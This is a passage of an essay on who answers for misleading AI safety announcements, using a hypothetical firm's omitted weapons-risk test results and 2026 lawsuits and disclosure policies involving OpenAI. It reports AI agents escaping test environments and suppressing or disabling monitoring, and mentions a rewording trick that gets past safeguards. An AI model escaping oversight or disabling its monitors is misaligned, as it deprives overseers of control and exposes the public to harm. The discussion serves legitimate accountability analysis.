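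On this reasoning, Larkfield knew about the 240 answers and knew that its announcement left them out. But the bank's crime required a wilful failure to report, which the jury could not establish merely by adding up what its employees knew. The jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. The bank also had a specific duty to file a form whenever certain facts were present. Larkfield had no duty to publish anything about Tern, and three departments had reviewed what it did publish. An investor could still argue that a company is indifferent to whether it misleads people if it checks every sentence but never the overall impression.

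In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld a ruling that the major tobacco companies had defrauded the public, but it doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to defraud by combining the states of mind of different employees.

There is a good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. If one employee knows half of a telephone number and another knows the rest, the company has the number and only needs to put the halves together. But the lawyers' wish to thwart attackers and the editor's wish to save space do not combine into an intent to deceive anybody.

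Erickson has a more practical objection to collective scienter. Nobody can know whether different employees hold pieces of information that would together contradict a public statement, so a company can do little to prevent that kind of "fraud", and punishing it would mainly discourage companies from speaking. The objection is less persuasive in Larkfield's case because the results were in a draft that two departments had read, and sending the final text back to the researchers would have taken almost no effort.

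### Intention in the company's design

Erickson wants courts to hold companies responsible for failures that were easily preventable. She proposes that courts deciding whether a company had scienter consider how it has organised itself. They would look at what employees must report, how they can raise problems, who oversees them and what the company does when it discovers a fraud. If these arrangements were bad enough, a court could infer that the company itself meant to deceive.

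Erickson's example extends the one about General Motors. The salespeople secretly agree to do just enough work to keep up appearances, and they sell nothing. Through a lie or a mistake, managers receive a report of a million sales, which they announce in good faith. None of the managers has scienter, so the usual rules would not make the company liable. Erickson argues that such a breakdown could hardly happen unless someone had designed the company, deliberately or recklessly, so that bad news would not reach the top. Conversely, if an employee evaded sensible controls, a court could decline to attribute his intent to the company. Federal sentencing guidelines already reduce a convicted company's fine by as much as 95% for such controls.

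A court would want to know why Larkfield didn't require anyone who had seen the test results to read the final text. Larkfield might answer that it was limiting how many people knew how to get past the safeguards. That is a legitimate reason to keep the editor from seeing the paragraph, but it doesn't explain why the head of research never saw what the editor wrote.

Erickson is right that senior people design a company's structure on purpose, but they may do so to save money or keep secrets and never think about misleading investors. If a court infers scienter because better procedures would have prevented the error, it is punishing carelessness, which scienter is supposed to exclude. Erickson's proposal is most convincing when someone warned the company about the weakness and it did nothing. Courts have not welcomed such ideas. In *Omnicare* the Sixth Circuit declined to look for scienter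 in "the corporation itself", which it called "highly theoretical".

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant goes further with her theory of systems intentionality. On her view, a company forms its intentions through its systems of conduct, meaning its policies, procedures and settled practices. A system is a method of getting something done, so a court can examine how it works, infer its purpose, and treat that purpose as the company's intention, without finding a person who had the same intention. The court can also infer that the company knows whatever must be known for the system to work. The theory suits automated processes particularly well, because there may be no employee whose mind a court could examine.

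Bant's approach resembles the philosophical accounts that look for a company's intentions in its structure or its record of behaviour, but it gives a judge something definite to examine. At Larkfield, that would be the vetting procedure. The procedure could be described as a system for keeping announcements accurate, safe and short, or as a system for removing bad news. Both descriptions fit, so the theory needs a criterion for which one reveals the intention. Larkfield's later conduct would help to decide. If it kept the same procedure after the newspaper story, fully aware of what it produced, it would be harder to describe the result as an accident.

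In *Productivity Partners* (2024), Australia's High Court considered a company that had changed its enrolment system for the worse. Captain Cook College taught vocational courses online to students who paid with government loans. Some of its recruiting agents had signed up people who did not want the courses or could not manage them. To guard against this, the college phoned new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and withdrew students who were not taking part before they became liable for the loan. In 2015, when its revenue was under pressure, the college dropped both protections. Enrolments rose, and many people ended up in debt for courses they never took up.

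The High Court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. The Australian statute expressly allows a court to find unconscionable conduct in a system or pattern of behaviour without identifying a particular victim, and it does not require an intention to exploit anyone. The court also held a former acting chief executive liable because he had known the essential facts, whether or not he had thought of the conduct as unconscionable.

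The case shows how a court can judge a company by what it removed from its own procedures. The equivalent at Larkfield would be if the company had required its head of research to read every announcement before publication, then dropped the rule because his corrections made its launches sound worrying. However, the case did not involve a misleading public statement. It is also not an example of a company that intended what no individual did, since its managers knew about the risk when they removed the protections.

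### Law that does without intent

Consumer protection law mostly avoids these problems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions, and the company's good faith is not a defence. Judges and regulators look at the net impression, the overall message an ordinary reader takes away, so a text can be deceptive even though each of its sentences is true.

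Some of POM Wonderful's advertisements for its pomegranate juice promoted a small study in which the juice had reduced the build-up of plaque in patients' arteries by 30%, without mentioning larger, later studies that had failed to confirm the benefit. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that many of POM's advertisements were deceptive. The FTC did not have to prove who had left the later studies out, or why.

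California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state can prove that a practice is "fraudulent" by showing that members of the public are likely to be deceived. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it need not prove that the company intended this or that anybody relied on the statement. The law can also cover statements outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over press releases and letters in which Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. A company's safety announcement might be covered too, at least if it is meant partly to win customers.

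Larkfield would probably lose under either law. A regulator could show the announcement to 1,000 people and ask whether anyone could get help with chemical weapons from Tern. If most of them said no, it would not matter that the researchers, the lawyers and the editor were all honest. Larkfield would not have had to publish the rewording trick. The one-sentence warning that the editor cut might have made the announcement lawful.

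Negligence, the basis of the charges over Boeing's press release, lies between fraud and strict rules like these.

### The California and Florida suits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments that they could not break out of. According to the state, these assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

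The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards, but writes that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could decide a securities fraud case. Under the "likely to deceive" standard, the state does not have to prove which happened. If one team at OpenAI promised constant oversight while another overlooked the warnings, the promise could still have been misleading.

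The state also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That report is evidence of how good the monitoring was. It doesn't show what the people who wrote the earlier assurances believed, but a court applying this standard would not need to find out. A company that expects its disclosures to be used this way may disclose less, although its earlier promises would then stay uncorrected for longer.

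OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. This response mainly concerns what OpenAI did after the break-in, not the earlier promises at issue in the deception claim. As The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes, no court has tested any of the state's allegations.

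Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe, reliable and trustworthy. It cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its messages assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also objects that advertisements showing people using ChatGPT to run farms or manage their health did not disclose that it could make mistakes or invent information. The state separately accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

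According to PPC Land, the ten counts in Florida's suit include deceptive acts and fraudulent misrepresentation. Under Florida's law on deceptive practices, as under California's, the test is whether a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Fraudulent misrepresentation requires that the speaker knew the statement was false. If it turned out that OpenAI's marketing staff had believed what they wrote and had never seen any internal warnings, the deceptive acts claim could survive while the fraud claim became much harder to prove.

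The Florida Attorney General's Office has brought claims against Altman personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed or approved the conduct it complains of. Florida is therefore not claiming that this was deception without an individual deceiver.

By mid-November, according to the Associated Press, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they said ChatGPT had done to children and adults. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. The allegations in these suits, too, are unproven.

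### Whose good faith counts under SB 53?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, falls between fraud law and consumer law. It bans developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk from AI or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model's help with a chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

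The act's exemption for statements made in good faith covers only those that were also reasonable, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still break the law.

The act does not specify whose good faith it means. If only the person who gave final approval counts, a company can protect itself by leaving that job to someone who does not know about the problem, the same loophole that troubled the courts in fraud cases. If everyone who worked on the statement must have acted in good faith, an otherwise honest company could lose its defence because one researcher noticed the problem and kept quiet. A court could instead use the list from *Omnicare* and count everyone who prepared or approved the statement, along with any senior managers who knowingly let it stand.

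Larkfield acted in good faith under all three rules, so its defence would depend on whose information the court considers when it asks whether the announcement was reasonable. Publishing those two sentences was reasonable given what the editor knew, but not given what Larkfield had in its files. Since the act places the duty on the developer, not the editor, the court has good reason to consider all the information the company could easily have gathered. Pooling employees' knowledge makes more sense here than in a fraud case, because reasonableness depends on what a careful company would have published, not on what anyone intended.

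The same questions can arise when a company interprets its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI's claims to follow its framework were misleading.

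OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with the law. The model's documentation had described the framework's wording as ambiguous. OpenAI interpreted the wording to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

Different people may write a framework, a test of the model's independence and a launch document. Suppose the staff who wrote the framework meant the safeguards to apply to every highly capable model, and lawyers who joined later sincerely read it differently. Nobody would have lied, but whether the lawyers' reading was reasonable would depend partly on the wording and partly on whether they had asked the staff who wrote it.

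Unlike Larkfield, OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model. Outsiders could compare the interpretation with the framework and object, as the Midas Project did. Publication is good evidence that the company was not hiding its interpretation, but it does not make the interpretation correct. It also does little for someone who has seen only a general promise that OpenAI follows its framework and has not read the technical documentation.

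## Who is responsible, and how could a company be made answerable?

A court can fine Larkfield over the Tern announcement without deciding which of its employees did wrong. To assign blame, we have to ask what each person could have known and done, including a vice president and an operations manager. The vice president gave the final approval after reading the two published sentences and checking that all three departments had signed. Years earlier, the operations manager had designed the review, in which a draft passes from research to legal to communications and never goes back.

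### How much is each person to blame?

Nobody at Larkfield intended to mislead readers. That leaves recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and negligence, which means missing a risk that a careful person in the same position would have seen.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Everything except the final wording | Asked to see the final text | Little or none, since nobody expected them to ask |
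| Lawyers | That an editor would shorten the text after them | Told the editor that the warning stood in for a whole paragraph | Negligence |
| Editor | That lawyers rarely keep a sentence for no reason | Asked why they had kept this one | Slight negligence at most |
| Vice president | That a safety announcement with only good news in it may be incomplete | Asked what the departments had taken out | Negligence |
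| Operations manager | That reviewers could not see each other's cuts | Sent the final text back to the researchers | Negligence, which affects every announcement |
| Larkfield | Everything, because its staff had the logs, the drafts and the final text | Any of these things | Negligence, if a company can be at fault |

The editor made the announcement misleading by cutting the warning, but she had the least reason to expect that result, which counts against blaming her most. The vice president and the operations manager changed none of the words, but they had more power than anyone else to prevent the mistake.

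Small changes to the story would make some of these people reckless. Suppose a researcher had complained after an earlier launch that the published text left out the worst result, and the operations manager had kept the process because it was quick. Or suppose the vice president never asked about cuts because he preferred not to know.

In the story, though, the only blame is for a few ordinary lapses, and they led the public to misunderstand a weapons risk. This mismatch between blame and harm is a responsibility deficit. List illustrates it with a case from Philip Pettit's article *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness", but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

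The ferry had sailed with its bow doors open. Its captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and he assumed they were shut because nobody had reported otherwise. Managers had turned down requests for a light on the bridge that would have shown him whether the doors were shut. Larkfield's vice president likewise took three signatures and no complaints to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Can blame disappear among many people?

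List credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with pointing out several ways to respond to an apparent deficit of responsibility. We can deny that the deficit exists, judge individuals by stricter standards, or accept that a company can be responsible too.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson took the stricter approach to individuals. In a 1980 article about government officials, he named the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. He asked what each person contributed and could have foreseen. He rejected the habit of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had no way of knowing, or blaming everyone together, which leaves no particular official answerable. In later work he gave more weight to the people who design and oversee an organisation. At Larkfield, this approach would shift attention from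 the editor to the operations manager, and the deficit would shrink.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees doubt that people escape responsibility as easily as is often thought. They hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if she is a competent agent, her action helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity not to contribute. The lawyers and the editor helped to cause the false impression, since either could have prevented it by leaving their part of the text alone. They are not excused because several people contributed, and their only good excuse is reasonable ignorance.

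In a 2018 article, Braham and van Hees proved a result that fits Larkfield's problem rather well. They distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. They show that, in a large class of situations, a procedure that gives no one the final say can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. At Larkfield, the lawyers are responsible for the missing paragraph and the editor for the missing warning, but nobody is responsible for the combination of the two omissions, which is what misled people.

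### Is the company fit to be blamed?

List's conditions for holding anyone responsible, which he adapts from his work with Pettit, apply to people and companies alike.

- **Moral agency.** It must be an agent that can judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgments.
- **Relevant information.** It must have the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- **Free choice.** It must have the freedom and control that its choices require.

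Larkfield meets the condition of free choice because nobody forced it to publish. Competition may have hurried it, but we still blame people who act under that pressure. The company also had reasonable access to the information, because the logs and the final text were in the same building. The editor lacked that access, so a company can be to blame for a statement whose final editor is nearly innocent.

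Moral agency is the most doubtful condition. Larkfield already refuses to publish a sentence that its researchers cannot support, so it can hold itself to a standard of honesty and act on it. A sceptic can reply that the staff make these judgments and the company merely collects them. Anyone who rejected List's position in the earlier dispute over group agency will reject it here for the same reason.

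If Larkfield meets the conditions, we can blame it for negligence without showing that it meant to mislead anyone. The claim that it is responsible is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it intended to mislead. Pettit also gives a practical reason for holding companies responsible. If only individuals could be blamed, people who wanted a harmful result could build an organisation in which nobody did enough to deserve blame.

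### Does blaming the company protect the people in it?

Companies can use individual blame to avoid corporate blame, and vice versa. Hyska recounts two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen attributed its emissions fraud to "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame. Hyska compares this second strategy to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that conducts electricity around whatever is inside it.

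Defenders of corporate blame can reply that blaming one party does not reduce the blame another deserves. If a collector pays a thief to steal a painting, both are fully to blame for the theft. Likewise, Larkfield can deserve full blame for the way it reviews its statements, and its vice president can deserve full blame for approving one without asking an obvious question. The SEC took this approach when it charged both Boeing and its chief executive over the same press release. Compensation is different, because a victim who has lost $1 million should not receive it twice.

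The reply shows that blaming the company need not protect anybody, but in practice it often will, because investigators have limited time and a company can offer a large payment to close a case. A regulator can guard against this by refusing to settle until the company has explained who made each decision. The explanation may clear most of the staff, as it would at Larkfield.

### What does a suspicious reviewer owe?

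Suppose the lawyer who cut the paragraph about the 240 dangerous answers has noticed that the last three announcements went out without their warnings about safeguards. She thinks this one may lose its warning too. Her cut misleads nobody as long as the warning stays in, and editing is not her job.

The lawyer could say that companies depend on people trusting their colleagues, and that rechecking everyone's work would make her a nuisance. That is a good reason not to correct the editor's prose. But she knows that the warning replaces a paragraph of alarming results, and the editor does not. Nobody after her in the process can supply that information.

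Her cut may not be harmless, either. She was entitled to remove the paragraph because the warning would make the same point, so if she doubts that the warning will survive, she also has reason to doubt that the cut is justified. She therefore owes the editor a short note explaining why the warning must stay, and she should ask to see the final text. She does not have to put the paragraph back, because her reason for keeping it from attackers still holds. But if she suspects the problem and says nothing, she is more than negligent, because she is knowingly risking that other people will be misled.

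If the final text arrives without the warning, she knows it will mislead people, so she should withhold her approval and say why in writing. If the vice president publishes it anyway, he does so knowing what she knows, and Larkfield has an individual wrongdoer. She should then go to someone who can overrule him, such as the board. The American Bar Association's model rules require a company's lawyer to take a matter to higher authority when the lawyer knows that someone is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially. Her moral duty starts earlier, because a suspicion is enough to oblige her to ask a five-minute question, though not enough to justify leaking the draft to a newspaper.

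Suppose several reviewers have the same suspicion. Each would rather object than let the announcement go out, but would prefer that a colleague did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Say each reviewer minds a misleading announcement ten times as much as the awkwardness of objecting. She will be undecided between objecting and keeping quiet when the chance that all the others keep quiet is one in ten. If there are *n* reviewers and each keeps quiet with probability *q*, this happens when *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1.

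| Reviewers who suspect a problem | Chance that any one of them keeps quiet | Chance that they all keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% |
| 10 | 77% | 8% |

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that somebody will notice a problem but, in this model, less likely that a person who notices will object. Real colleagues can talk to each other, which should help, but they may not if each assumes the others signed because they were satisfied. Hyska describes a similar state, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone in a group holds the same view but believes the others do not.

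### Letting reviewers see the cuts

The easiest remedy is to give the editor the information they lacked. Larkfield could keep a log of omissions with the draft and require every reviewer to read it before signing. For Tern, the lawyers' entry might have been: "Removed results of tests run without safeguards, because details would help attackers. Readers will not learn that the model can give dangerous help. The last sentence covers this, so keep it." An editor who had read that would not have thought the last sentence was a truism. The entry omits the rewording trick, so the log need not spread dangerous details around the company.

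A log cannot record results that never reached a draft, such as something a tester found but didn't report. It also works only if people take it seriously, and after fifty launches reviewers might just tick a box saying they had read it.

### One person who answers for the impression

No department at Larkfield had the job of asking what readers would conclude. The company could give one named person that job and the power to stop an announcement. This would address the result Braham and van Hees proved, because one person would have the final say over the whole announcement. It would also help with the volunteer's dilemma, since she could not assume that someone else would speak up.

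Before publication, she could gauge what readers would think by testing the draft on fifty outsiders, using the kind of survey a regulator might run afterwards.

But Larkfield could defeat the purpose by choosing someone who knew little. A company that already promotes press officers for their confidence might fill this post the same way.

### Signing for the whole

American law has tried to stop executives from benefiting from their own ignorance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign its annual and quarterly reports. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and its financial information gives a fair picture of the company's condition. They also certify that they have set up controls to bring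 important information to them and have recently checked whether the controls work. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the offence is wilful.

The certificate about controls would have made a difference at Larkfield. Its chief executive had never heard of the 240 answers, so she could have signed the rest in good faith. But unless she had failed to check, she could not honestly have certified that Larkfield had a working system for telling her about such things.

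The model has weaknesses. Accountants have detailed rules for presenting a fair picture of a company's finances, whereas standards for reporting AI safety tests, such as STREAM, are new and voluntary. Executives also tend to ask each department head to certify their own department's part before they sign. At Larkfield, research, legal and communications would each vouch for their own part, which is how the problem arose. And a signature does not prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

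### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, after the dispute over the German wiki, OpenAI adopted a procedure for telling the public about its models' misbehaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

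Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. That removes one of the filters described earlier, the requirement that a worrying result be repeated before anyone publishes it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI described its initial reports as a first set, not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew about. If Larkfield had added a similar sentence about its test results, fewer readers would have taken the announcement as complete.

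The framework would still have helped little in Tern's case. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. When Larkfield switched off the safeguards and Tern answered 240 dangerous requests, the model arguably did what the testers had set it up to do. The framework also deals with model behaviour, so an employee who thinks a company statement is misleading would need another channel.

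OpenAI also set no fixed timetable for the framework's slowest track, which will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties. The case that prompted the framework involved a wiki that belonged to somebody else, so it might have had no deadline either. Security and legal obligations can delay publication too. These exceptions are reasonable, since a company should warn a victim before it tells the public, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is delaying for these reasons or for its own convenience.

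OpenAI had meanwhile accepted firmer deadlines by signing the European Union's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Those reports go to regulators, so they make a company answerable to officials before they help readers.

### Evaluators inside the company

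Internal procedures will not find a blind spot that everyone in a company shares. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Access determines what evaluators can see, but not what they may publish or whether they must compare the company's announcements with the evidence.

Letting outsiders assess its safety claims can make a company partly answerable for them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". It will publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential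 information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms are close to what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends.

Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Under the same terms, an evaluator who heard about the 240 answers from a Larkfield researcher could not publish them until Larkfield formally confirmed them or she found them in the logs.

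Critics think OpenAI has offered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Slack messages are especially relevant to misleading statements because someone might have predicted there how the public would react. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

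None of the assessments OpenAI has described would include checking a press release. Apollo could confirm every claim in its remit while an announcement about the same model misled people. To fix this, an evaluator who has seen the evidence could read each safety announcement before launch and publish her view on whether it gives a fair picture. Any company that pledged to admit evaluators could add this small task.

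### Can staff object?

The lawyer with the suspicion is more likely to speak up if her job is safe. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, welcomed the policy's changes making safety concerns a separate category and giving the compliance team a central role. The second change eased the group's worry about conflicts of interest in the legal team.

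When an employee escalates a safety concern, OpenAI's reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. Somebody should have asked that about Tern. But OpenAI's listed examples of safety concerns are about models, safeguards and launch processes, not misleading announcements. The nearest example is "gaps" in launch processes, and an employee might reasonably wonder whether that covers a sentence left out of an announcement.

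OpenAI's policy also protects employees who report to outside authorities, meaning regulators, legislators and other government bodies. It does not list private evaluators, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so an employee who works with evaluators has to know exactly what she may share.

Three dismissals made this uncertainty more pressing. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three people who worked on safety, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company told him he had spoken too much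 to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Wang's account that OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked its IT staff to remove.

According to OpenAI, whose account The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company wrote that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to go into detail because it generally keeps employment matters private.

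Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers may be correct that the reasons were a pretext. Neither side has claimed that anyone lost a job for objecting to a draft announcement, so the case isn't direct evidence about vetting, but other employees can still draw inferences from it. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI were entirely in the right, because staff who do not know which act was the offence may avoid anything similar.

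The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi considers the request sensible and reports that OpenAI told staff it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

Clear rules would help a reviewer too, but she also needs a fast answer. Larkfield could require the vice president to reply in writing to any reviewer's objection before publishing, and keep both the objection and the reply. Objecting would then be a routine part of a reviewer's job rather than whistleblowing, and investigators could later see who knew what.

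### What would these remedies cost?

If a log entry predicted that readers would miss something important, investors could use it to help prove that Larkfield knew its announcement was misleading. California has already quoted OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. Larkfield's lawyers might therefore keep the log vague, or route it through their own office so that they could claim confidentiality.

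American aviation offers one way around this. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A law could similarly stop plaintiffs from using an omission log to prove intent, but only if the company fixed the problem before publishing.

The remedies may also make statements longer, and people who would read two sentences may not finish two pages, which can leave them no better informed. But a company can usually disclose an omission in less space than the omitted material would take. Larkfield's announcement had 27 words, and it could have published these 29 instead: "Tern's safeguards blocked all 400 requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Without them, the model can give such help, and people will try to get around them." This version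 gives attackers almost no information. A launch with ten mixed results would need more room, but the company could give the number of omitted tests in one sentence.

The named person could become a scapegoat if the company dismissed her after a scandal and kept the process that caused it. British banking rules suggest a partial safeguard. Banks must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important area, and regulators can act against that manager if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager who asked the right questions and received false answers would have a defence. At Larkfield, the person responsible would also need access to the test logs and the power to delay a launch. If the company named its editor but still did not let her see the logs, she could be blamed for false statements she had no way to check.
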